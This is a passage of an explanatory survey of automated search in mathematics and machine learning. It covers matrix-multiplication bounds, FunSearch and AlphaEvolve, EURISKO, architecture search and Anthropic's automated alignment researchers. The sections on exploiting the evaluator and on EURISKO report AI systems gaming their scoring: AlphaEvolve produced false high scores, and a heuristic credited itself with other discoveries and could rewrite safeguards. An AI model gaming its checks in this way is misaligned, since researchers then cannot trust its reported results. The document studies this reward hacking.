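| 4 × 4 | modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | AlphaTensor, 2022 |
| 5 × 5 | modulo 2 | 96 | 95 | Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022 |
| 5 × 5 | ordinary numbers | 97 | 93 | Moosbauer and Poole, 2025 |
| 6 × 6 | ordinary numbers | 160 | 153 | Moosbauer and Poole, 2025 |
| 4 × 4 | complex numbers | 49 | 48 | AlphaEvolve, 2025 |
| 4 × 4 | any that allows halving | 49 | 48 | Dumas and colleagues, 2025 |

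### Very large matrices

Theorists mostly care about how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n becomes very large. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n that describes this growth, up to arbitrarily small margins. The product has n² entries, so ω is at least 2. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), many mathematicians still hoped that ω was exactly 2.

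If a scheme multiplies n × n matrices with r multiplications, and still works when the entries are themselves matrices, then ω is at most log r / log n. AlphaEvolve's 4 × 4 scheme uses 48 multiplications, which gives a bound of 2.79, but Coppersmith and Winograd had already proved a bound of 2.376 by 1990. A 4 × 4 scheme would need 26 or fewer multiplications to beat that. The records for small matrices therefore had no effect on the best bound for ω.

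| Date | Upper bound on ω | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.81 | Strassen's 2 × 2 scheme |
| 1987 | 2.479 | Strassen's laser method |
| 1990 | 2.376 | Coppersmith and Winograd |
| 2023 to 2025 | 2.371866, 2.371552, 2.371339 | refinements of the laser method |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | the same method, with AlphaEvolve |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | an OpenAI model |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | an OpenAI model |

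*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) explains the laser method behind most of these bounds. The method starts from a table that takes little work to compute and contains several overlapping matrix products. It combines many copies of the table into a much larger one, then sets selected parts to zero until a huge number of separate matrix products remain.

The recent refinements led to an optimisation problem in which any valid choice of parameters proves a bound on ω. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) reformulated this problem to handle about 7 million parameters instead of 25,000. Their own optimisation program then lowered the bound by 0.000097. They next had AlphaEvolve rewrite the program, testing each version with a five-hour run, which brought the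 total reduction to 0.000162. They confirmed the result in exact fractions. Search helped with ω once people had turned the question into a finite problem, but about 60% of this small gain came before they used AlphaEvolve. Dupont and colleagues thought that a larger improvement would probably need new mathematical ideas.

### OpenAI settles the exponent

An AI model supplied such ideas within two months. OpenAI's proof that ω is at most 9/4 lowered the bound by about 750 times as much as the August result had. The proof starts from the fact that polynomials can be multiplied using few multiplications of numbers. The usual way to multiply two polynomials with ten coefficients each takes 100 multiplications. Evaluating both at 19 points, multiplying the pairs of values and finding the polynomial that passes through the results takes only 19, not counting multiplications by fixed numbers. The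 proof then breaks up bundles of polynomial products that share a factor until only matrix products are left, as Amanov and colleagues explain.

The original proof covered complex numbers and showed that a fast algorithm exists, but did not write one down. Amanov and colleagues extended it to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide as usual. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) and Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) gave explicit algorithms. Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of the proof's ingredients could give a bound below 9/4.

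On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that no other method can do better either, so ω is exactly 9/4. A search for faster methods could not have proved this, just as Lander and Parkin's program could not have proved Euler's conjecture. Earlier lower bounds on the number of operations were only constant multiples of n², such as 2.5n². In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) found the lower bound even more shocking than the answer. He had not expected any lower bound on ω above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the most famous open conjecture about computation.

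Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument. If an algorithm beat an exponent of 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it repeatedly to shrink a certain kind of network, which tests whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network would be smaller than a separate theorem allows.

The proof comes with Lean code. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an outside group rebuilt all 257,771 lines and that two independent checkers accepted them.

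These proofs did not come from a search over multiplication schemes. OpenAI published the 9/4 upper bound in its October collection, which it produced with a general-purpose internal model. The average result in that collection took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, so most attempts probably produced nothing worth publishing.

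Knowing ω won't make computers multiply matrices faster, as Maier points out, because it describes only how the number of operations grows as matrices become extremely large. It also doesn't settle how few multiplications small matrices need. OpenAI's paper includes a lower bound for each size, which the Lean proof does not cover, but for 4 × 4 matrices that bound is only 12 multiplications, far below the 47 or 48 that searches have reached.

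## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve on open problems in mathematics

AlphaEvolve, which found the scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, is a general system for problems whose solutions a program can score. It grew out of FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. In both systems, a language model writes programs, the programs produce solutions, and the best programs become the starting point for new ones.

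### FunSearch and cap sets

A FunSearch user writes an evaluator, which runs a program and scores its output, and a skeleton program with one function left open. FunSearch then repeats three steps:

1. Pick two earlier versions of the function, favouring high scores and short code.
2. Show them to the language model in order of score, labelled as versions 0 and 1, and ask for version 2.
3. Run the new version. Discard it if it takes too long or gives an invalid output, and otherwise store it with its score.

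FunSearch evolves several populations of programs separately. Every four hours it deletes the worse half of the populations and restarts each one from a top program in a surviving population, so an unpromising approach can't take up the whole search. The published results took about a million samples from the language model.

The best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each digit being 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to zero in every position, counting modulo 3. For n = 2, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding 22 would mean it was no longer a cap set, because 00 + 11 + 22 gives 3, which counts as 0, in both positions. When FunSearch appeared, mathematicians knew the largest possible size of a cap set only up to n = 6.

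The skeleton starts with an empty collection and repeatedly adds the highest-priority list that doesn't break the rule. The language model writes only the function that sets the priorities. Because the skeleton enforces the rule, any program that runs produces a valid cap set, and its score is the size of that set. For n = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any previously known, although only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

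A related number, the capacity, measures how fast the largest cap set grows with n. FunSearch first raised the best lower bound on it from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the winning program and noticed that it treated the twelve positions as four groups of three. Rotating the positions within a group left the solution unchanged. They restricted the search to solutions with this kind of symmetry, which made lists of 24 digits manageable, and the bound rose to 2.2202. About four-fifths of the gain therefore came after people changed the formulation. The upper bound at the time was 2.756, so most of the gap between the bounds remained.

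### AlphaEvolve searches for search methods

AlphaEvolve uses the same loop as FunSearch with stronger language models. It can rewrite hundreds of lines of code instead of one short function, and it needs thousands of samples instead of millions. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao et al., 2025) reports the results of trying AlphaEvolve on 67 problems.

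A computer can often score a construction much faster than a language model can write a program. If each program produces only one construction, the language model limits the speed of the search. In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, each program is therefore a search method. AlphaEvolve gives it the best construction found so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on it, then scores the program by the best construction it finds. One call to the language model can then lead to millions of candidates.

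Programs that explore widely tend to work better early in the search, and programs that make small, specialised refinements tend to work better later. The final construction is often the work of several programs, each improving on the previous one's output. People usually can't learn much from reading these programs, but they can check and study the construction.

AlphaEvolve also has a mode for finding a single program that works for every size of a problem. This is harder, but it can lead to a theorem. For a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction in three dimensions. Google's reasoning system Deep Think proved a formula for the construction's size, and AlphaProof formalized the proof in Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

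### Results on 67 problems

On most of the problems AlphaEvolve only matched the best known result. It improved on several and fell short on some others. These are some of the improvements:

| Problem | Better is | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere of the same size, in 11 dimensions | higher | 592 | 593 |
| Flattest distribution for the sum of two random numbers | lower | 1.50992 | 1.5032 |
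| A related inequality about such sums | higher | 0.88922 | 0.961 |
| Difference bases | lower | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |

The second problem is to choose a distribution on an interval of length ½ so that the sum of two independent draws from it has a density with the lowest possible peak. Beating the previous record took a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap language model. On the third problem, AlphaEvolve's first attempt reached 0.8962. Other researchers then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust a candidate in the direction that improves it fastest. When Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it also arrived at gradient-based methods and reached 0.961.

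"Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale" concludes that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find by combining standard ideas. It also concludes that AlphaEvolve is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. Matrix multiplication was such a problem, since AlphaEvolve only slightly lowered the bound on the exponent and a general-purpose model later settled it with new ideas.

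### Hints and expert users

AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the record for difference bases by itself, but it did after the researchers gave it code for a classical construction, Singer difference sets. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to some n. For example, 0, 1, 4 and 6 give every number from 1 to 6. The goal is to cover a long range with few numbers, and the score is the square of the set's size, divided by n.

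A much smaller hint was enough for the Nikodym problem, which is set in a finite plane with q² points and q points on every line. For each point of the plane, a Nikodym set must contain some line through that point, except possibly the point itself. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, which mathematicians already knew for the values of q being tested. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^1.5 points, and eventually several that matched the known result. For q near 10,000, ignoring constant factors, q^1.5 is about a million points and q log q is about 92,000.

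The hint contained no method, but it may have worked because it showed that the current approach was far from the best one and not worth refining further. Nobody can confidently give such a hint on an open problem.

Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. They took a few hours at most, on average, to set up a problem, but other users may need longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

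### Exploiting the evaluator

AlphaEvolve sometimes raised its score by exploiting faults in the evaluator. In the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve had to find a function that makes certain integrals large, and the evaluator estimated those integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a very irregular function for which the estimates were wrong, so it got impossibly high scores.

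If the researchers tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width. A computer can calculate the integral of a step function exactly, as a finite sum, so this change would also close the loophole. They found other loopholes where an evaluator checked a condition at only some points or relied on answers from a cheap language model. A small false improvement would have been harder to notice than an impossible score and could have passed for a new record.

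The evaluator also has to guide the search. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) describes running AlphaEvolve about ten times on each of three open problems. Between runs he closed loopholes and revised the scoring. Without credit for partial progress, the search tended to stall or exploit the evaluator. The work produced new conjectures but no proofs.

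### Simple methods against evolutionary search

None of these results shows that the evolutionary part of the system is necessary. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two other methods. The simpler one samples 2,000 independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The other, conditioned sampling, generates 20 programs per round, using prompts that include three random programs from the previous round and their scores. It starts again from scratch after ten rounds. Unlike an evolutionary system, it doesn't favour high-scoring programs.

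On the nine test problems, all taken from AlphaEvolve's set, conditioned sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four and tied on two. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four. But on the 11-dimensional sphere problem, both simple methods reached only 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably used a larger budget and more expert knowledge. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have affected individual comparisons.

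The formulation made a larger difference than the choice of method. Gideoni and colleagues' new formulation of one inequality problem lowered the bound far more than search had. The published formulation built every candidate from four standard functions, while theirs allowed eight and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. They also worsened the formulation of a circle-packing problem, where the aim is to maximize the sum of the radii, by banning circles with a radius above 0.1. All three methods then reached the same total, 2.514, instead of about 2.63. On these problems, even a crude search could find roughly the best solution that the formulation allowed. None of the systems could change the formulation, because people had fixed it in the evaluator.

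Expert hints that help one method do not always help another. The detailed prompt that helped ShinkaEvolve pack circles made both simple methods do slightly worse.

Some evidence suggests that the design of the search matters. In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) report that their evolutionary system beat both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, two other open-source systems, on six of nine problems under matched conditions. Removing parts of the system made it worse. But a better evolutionary system might still have little advantage over conditioned sampling, which did about as well as ShinkaEvolve.

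*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) suggests why simple methods do so well. It examines 121 runs, each with 100 rounds of search, from four evolutionary systems. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the system added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier. On the mathematical problems, the best program was typically only six edits away from the starting one, so most of the search went into branches that did not lead to the best program.

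Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs and used a standard optimiser to adjust only the numbers in the code. With 24 evaluations per program, this matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases. On these problems, then, much of the later search was tuning numbers, and doing so less efficiently than the optimiser.

### Noisy scores

A mathematical evaluator usually gives a program the same score every time. Designs for AI agents are harder to score, because a language model may answer the same question differently on each attempt. Gideoni and colleagues studied searches for ways to chain model calls, where the evaluation used 30 competition questions, each asked three times. Because the answers varied, the searches chose designs that did worse than a majority vote.

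They estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a typical score to half a percentage point would take more than 60 repetitions per question. With three repetitions, the standard deviation is therefore over two points. If a search tests 50 equally good designs, the highest score will be about five points above their true accuracy purely by luck.

The results are consistent with this. The selected designs scored more than ten points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones. A majority vote, which takes the most common of several answers to the same question, lost only about five points, probably because the new questions were harder.

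The searches produced better designs than the ones they selected. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising designs more thoroughly, one from independent sampling performed about as well as a majority vote of ten answers. They estimate that retesting only the top fifth costs half as much as testing every design thoroughly.

### FunSearch's bin-packing rules on other inputs

A search can also choose a solution that works only on the kind of input used to score it. Besides cap sets, Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch on bin packing, where the aim is to fit items of different sizes into as few fixed-capacity bins as possible. The items arrive one at a time, and each must be placed before the next arrives. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it.

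FunSearch found bin-packing rules that did much better than best fit on new items drawn from the distributions it had trained on. For 100,000 items from one of these, a Weibull distribution, its rule used 0.03% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit.

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested five bin-packing rules found with language models and five designed by humans on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. Best fit, one of the human-designed rules, came first overall. One of FunSearch's rules came second, but the one trained on the Weibull distribution came last, using on average 113% more bins than the minimum, compared with 6% for best fit. A specialised rule can still be useful to someone who knows what the items will look like.

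*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) explains why the rules succeed where they do. One of them handles items of size 20 to 100 in bins of capacity 150. It puts an item in a bin if that leaves at most 7 units of space, and otherwise uses the first bin that would have more than 21 left. This avoids gaps of 8 to 21 units, which almost no later item could fill. Avoiding them helps only when many more items are coming, and best fit does better with fewer than 90 items.

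Herrmann and Pallez turned the idea into a simple rule with two adjustable thresholds. After a few minutes of tuning on a laptop, it slightly outperformed FunSearch's rules on both of FunSearch's training distributions, and it was easy to adjust for others. They found no earlier work on either distribution, so FunSearch had beaten a general-purpose rule but not a serious human attempt at the same problem. They acknowledge that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find theirs, as a similar hint had helped AlphaEvolve with Nikodym sets.

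## Searching for learning methods: EURISKO, network architectures and optimisers

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve look for solutions to particular problems. Since the 1970s, researchers have also tried using automated search to find better ways of discovering or learning, which people could then use on many problems, including the search for still better methods.

### AM

Douglas Lenat's 1976 doctoral thesis described AM, the Automated Mathematician, a program with no particular problem to solve. Lenat gave it 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for inventing new concepts and judging how interesting they were. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes how AM reached the prime numbers. One heuristic was to study the inverse of an interesting operation, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another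 was to look for extreme cases, which led it to numbers with only two divisors. AM later proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

After about 200 discoveries, the share of AM's concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to under 10%. For example, it defined numbers that were both odd and even.

Lenat later concluded that AM had worked because of its programming language, Lisp. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. The program for "set of sets" checked that something was a set whose members were all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gave a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Many mathematical ideas have very short definitions in Lisp, so a small change to one definition often produced another useful one. Once the definitions had grown to half a page, small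 changes mostly produced nonsense.

Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, found a further problem after partly rebuilding AM. AM's step from sets to numbers depended on a heuristic that could work only once, because it couldn't process the kind of concept it produced. AM had defined a class of collections whose members were all the same symbol. Lenat recognised that these behaved like whole numbers and named the class "Numbers", so some of the discovery came from his interpretation of the output.

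Ritchie and Hanna (1984) criticised AI researchers for building impressive programs without stating clearly what made them work, and used AM as an example. Some of AM's published rules used undefined phrases such as "structurally similar". Lenat accepted much of the criticism, and explained that the 243 published rules corresponded to about 150 in the program, some of them very large. Other researchers were therefore unlikely to be able to tell which parts of AM had produced its results.

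### Heuristics that rewrite heuristics

Lenat thought AM had stalled because its heuristics suited sets but not number theory, which it had moved on to. His next program, EURISKO, stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so that heuristics could modify one another. Lenat's paper *EURISKO* gives an example from 1983 or earlier, in which one heuristic recommended generalising anything that had often succeeded. The program applied this to another heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in its conditions. The new version seemed relevant more often but never actually was, so the program deleted it and added a rule against that kind of change.

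For years this approach produced terrible results. Each heuristic was two large blocks of code, some over a page long, and random changes usually broke them. Lenat gradually divided the blocks into many small parts with specific purposes, which cut the average length from 60 lines to three. Changes then produced useful heuristics much more often. As with FunSearch's cap sets, the search improved after a person changed the form of the candidates.

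### The Traveller tournament

EURISKO's best-known success was in the wargame Traveller, where players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. A ship has about 50 characteristics with roughly ten options each, which allows some 10⁵⁰ designs, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships. Lenat typed in 146 concepts describing the game and gave EURISKO a conventional fleet of 20 large ships to start from. EURISKO then changed the fleet, simulated battles between versions and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules.

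The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle it lost 50 ships while destroying all 20 of its opponent's. The fleet also included a tiny ship that almost no enemy could hit, an idea that came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat was the only survivor. EURISKO won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, but it won again in 1982. Johnson reports that they then threatened to end the tournament if it won a third time, so Lenat stopped entering.

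Neither Lenat nor anyone else connected with the program had played the game before the first tournament. The game's designers had used a mathematical model to look for the best fleet and settled on about 20 huge ships, which most of the human players also chose. The search clearly beat them. But the fleet that came second in 1981 was similar to EURISKO's, though less extreme, so at least one other entrant had found much of the same idea.

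Lenat also did much of the work. About every 12 hours of computing, he read the results, deleted heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded those he liked. The search took 1,300 hours, which suggests about a hundred reviews. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

Many of the winning ideas exploited oddities in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat acknowledged that such tricks had little to do with real naval design. But his aim was to win the tournament, and the simulated battles followed the tournament's rules. If he had used the game as a proxy for real combat, the same designs would have been reward hacking.

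### The heuristic that took credit

EURISKO hacked its own internal scores. Every concept had a value of up to 1,000 and a record of what had created it, and heuristics gained value when they helped to make good discoveries. One new heuristic quickly reached 999. Lenat examined it and found that when a valuable conjecture appeared, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This was hard to prevent, because the heuristics could modify EURISKO's code, including any safeguard that Lenat added. He eventually put a small part of the program where the heuristics could not change it. Another heuristic recommended deleting all machine-made heuristics, but by luck that heuristic was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

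In Traveller, a fleet could not change the rules that decided who won. EURISKO's heuristics had no such outside test, because their value depended on records they could edit and otherwise on Lenat's opinion.

### Why progress ran out

EURISKO did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting, but it produced no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that little was left for simple methods to find because so many great mathematicians had already explored these subjects. He had more success with three-dimensional computer chips, a new field in which roughly one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting.

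In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown explained that discovering heuristics had turned out to be much harder than they first realised. Lenat had assumed that he could search for heuristics just as AM had searched for mathematical concepts. But AM had benefited from the close fit between Lisp and mathematics, and heuristics had no such ready-made language. In each new field, somebody first had to find a notation in which small changes to an idea usually made sense.

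By 1987 Lenat had a different explanation: a program needs a vast amount of everyday knowledge. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, complained that nobody had tested any of these explanations experimentally. He suspected that AM's starting operations led to so many interesting concepts that almost any search would have found some. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, already had some evidence for this. With a different set of operations and no heuristics to guide the search, Shen's program rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and many of AM's other concepts. Shen still had to choose the operations, so the result suggests that AM's success was due less to its heuristics and more to the person who designed the search.

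### Searching for network architectures

Thirty years later, machine-learning researchers ran a similar test on a much more expensive kind of search. A neural network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them. People had designed the successful architectures by hand, until Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, automated the process:

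1. A small network, the controller, writes a description of an architecture one choice at a time. For each layer of an image classifier it picks the height, width and number of the filters that scan the image, with four options for each. It also picks which earlier layers to connect to.
2. The system builds that network and trains it on 45,000 small images from a standard dataset, CIFAR-10.
3. It measures the trained network's accuracy on another 5,000 images.
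4. It adjusts the controller so that choices that led to high accuracy become more likely.

The filter choices alone allow 64 versions of each layer, or about 10²⁷ architectures with 15 layers. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 of them, using 800 graphics processors at once. Two surveys differ on how long this took. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports two weeks and *AutoML* (2019) reports 28 days, equivalent to about 31 and 61 years on a single processor.

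The best network the search found misclassified 3.65% of the test images, compared with 3.74% for the best earlier network of similar design. Zoph and Le's comparison also includes a version of DenseNet, a network designed by people, that had an error rate of 3.46%. The search had roughly matched the experts, which was impressive for a system that started from scratch, and many researchers began working on faster versions.

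### Random search does about as well

Early papers on architecture search rarely included a strong baseline. Some compared their method with random search, but tried only a few random architectures. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested a stronger version of random search, which trained each sampled architecture briefly and spent more time only on the promising ones. On CIFAR-10, this version reached an error of 2.85%, compared with the 2.89% previously reported for ENAS, a leading search method. The two were almost equal on a language task. DARTS, a newer method, still did better than this random search.

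Li and Talwalkar then let all the candidates share one set of trained weights, a shortcut that DARTS and ENAS also used to avoid training every network separately. With this change, random search beat the published results on the language task and came close to DARTS on images. They also checked 12 papers from major conferences on new search methods, and none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

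Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, used an even weaker baseline, the average of eight random architectures with no selection. They tested eight search methods on five image datasets and trained the random architectures the same way as those each method found. The search did worse than the random average in 13 of the 40 comparisons, and the largest gain was under 3%.

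Their further experiments on CIFAR-10 show where the accuracy came from. All but one of these figures come from the set of architectures that DARTS searches.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Simplest and most elaborate training recipe | over 3 |
| Best and worst of 214 random architectures | 1.4 |
| Best search method and its random average | 0.7 |
| Standard operations and a deliberately poor set | 0.2 |
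| Same architecture trained from two random starts | 0.13 on average |

People had already made the most important decisions. DARTS searches for the contents of a small block, called a cell, while people decide how many copies to use, how to connect them, and how to train the finished network. Even the worst of the 214 random architectures classified 96.18% of the images correctly, so searching could improve accuracy only slightly. With the most elaborate training procedure, the best of eight random architectures came within a quarter of a percentage point of the best published result.

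The hand-made search space also limited what a search could find. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a hand-designed architecture that today's large language models use. Zoph and Le's search for language models considered only recurrent cells, which process a text one step at a time. That search could not have found the transformer with any amount of computing power, because the transformer has no recurrent cell and its layers compare all the words in a passage directly.

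### Learned optimisers

During training, an optimiser calculates how to change each of a network's weights. It uses the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error. People designed the standard optimisers, such as Adam, and users normally have to tune settings such as the size of each step.

In 2022 Metz and colleagues at Google replaced the hand-written rule with a neural network, VeLO. They trained it on a wide range of small machine-learning tasks so that it would learn to train other networks without any tuning. This took about 4,000 TPU-months, or over 300 years on one of Google's AI chips. On their own set of test tasks, VeLO usually trained networks faster than Adam with a tuned step size.

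An independent test was much less favourable. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk and colleagues ran VeLO on a standard suite of training problems from the industry group MLCommons. VeLO did not reduce the training error faster than competing optimisers, and the networks it trained were not reliably better. VeLO also had one important setting that users had to tune for each problem, although it was meant to avoid tuning.

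Lion, which Chen and colleagues at Google described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), was more successful. They searched over short programs, starting from a version of Adam. They scored candidates on small, cheap tasks and then tested the best ones on progressively larger tasks, because many rules that worked on small networks failed on bigger ones. Finally, they removed the parts of the winning program that made no difference. Apart from a term that shrinks all the weights slightly, two lines remain, where g is the current gradient for a weight and m is a running average of past gradients:

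- Move the weight by a fixed amount, in the direction that opposes the sign of 0.9m + 0.1g.
- Replace m with 0.99m + 0.01g.

Lion needs less memory than Adam because it stores one running average per weight instead of two. It trained image classifiers better than Adam did, but it was often only about as good on language models, where Adam remained the usual choice. Lion probably benefited from being short, because people could read the rule, simplify it and test it on large networks. VeLO's rule consists of a neural network's weights, which are much harder to inspect or repair.

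### AI agents as machine-learning researchers

Today's AI agents can do much more than these systems. They can read papers, write training code, run experiments and revise their approach, so nobody has to list the possible designs in advance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

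This is strong evidence that agents can improve a quantity that a computer can measure quickly, but weaker evidence that they can improve the training of the largest models, where one run may be too expensive to repeat. Researchers usually have to try an idea on small models first, and the best idea at that size may not be the best at full size. Yang and colleagues saw this even with small image classifiers. When they trained each of 32 architectures with different numbers of cells, some moved by as many as 18 places in the ranking. Some of this was noise, since training the same networks from a different random start also changed the order considerably.

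Gains carry over more safely when the agent makes existing calculations faster without changing what they compute. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up a matrix-multiplication routine used to train its Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%. Engineers could check that the new code gave the right results and time it in the real system. A new optimiser changes the trained model, so a team has to train models with it and test them.

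A team can check whether such a gain will hold for larger models by testing the new method at several model sizes against a well-tuned standard method. Suppose the new method saves 10% of the compute on a small model, 5% on one ten times as large and 2% on one a hundred times as large. An agent that saw only the first result would report a clear success, but the trend suggests the method would save almost nothing on the models that cost the most to train.

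## Anthropic's automated researchers on weak-to-strong supervision

AI agents can work on an alignment problem in the same way if someone can turn the problem into a score. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic did this for weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable AI model with only a less capable model as its teacher.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Developers train today's models to behave well partly by having people rate their answers. This stops working if people can't tell good answers from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which nobody could reliably check for safety. Nobody could experiment on such a model yet, so the team, then at OpenAI, studied a stand-in where a small language model plays the part of the human:

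1. Train the small model on correct labels and measure its accuracy on new examples. This is the weak performance.
2. Have the small model label more examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. The large model is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from the teacher to the ceiling that the student covers:

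PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 64.6%. The PGR is then 4.6 / 20 = 0.23. For a PGR of 0.97, the student would have to reach 79.4%. A student that did worse than its teacher would have a negative PGR.

A student can beat its teacher because a large model has often learned what a good answer looks like before this training starts, so the teacher's labels only need to show it which task to do. But the student can also learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. When Burns and colleagues had a model at the level of GPT-2 teach GPT-4, plain training on the teacher's labels typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks. Rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's, raised this to nearly 80%. On the task of predicting which chatbot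 answers people prefer, however, plain training usually recovered only about 10%. This is worrying because alignment training relies on such predictions.

Using a small model as a stand-in for human supervisors could also make the problem easier than the real one. A future model may be very good at predicting what people would say, which would make human mistakes easier to copy than a small model's mistakes. Today's large models have also read a great deal of text by competent people, so human-level answers are already familiar to them, while knowledge beyond the human level might be harder to draw out.

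### Nine agents and a scoring server

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher with half a billion parameters, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and a student with four billion, Qwen3-4B-Base. Models this small take less than two hours to train. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The test examples came partly from the same sources as the training data and partly from two other benchmarks.

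Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. One method trained the student on all the teacher's labels, and another used only the labels the teacher was confident about. The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23.

The team then ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as automated alignment researchers, each on its own isolated machine with code for the human baselines and tools for training models. The agents posted findings on a shared forum and exchanged code. They didn't have the correct labels, so to test an idea, an agent sent its student's predictions to a server, which returned the PGR. The agents were the generator and the server was the checker. People had already fixed the formulation by choosing the models, the data and the score.

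The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours of work. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

### How one of the methods works

One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.78, tries to work out where the teacher is wrong and correct its labels before the student learns from them:

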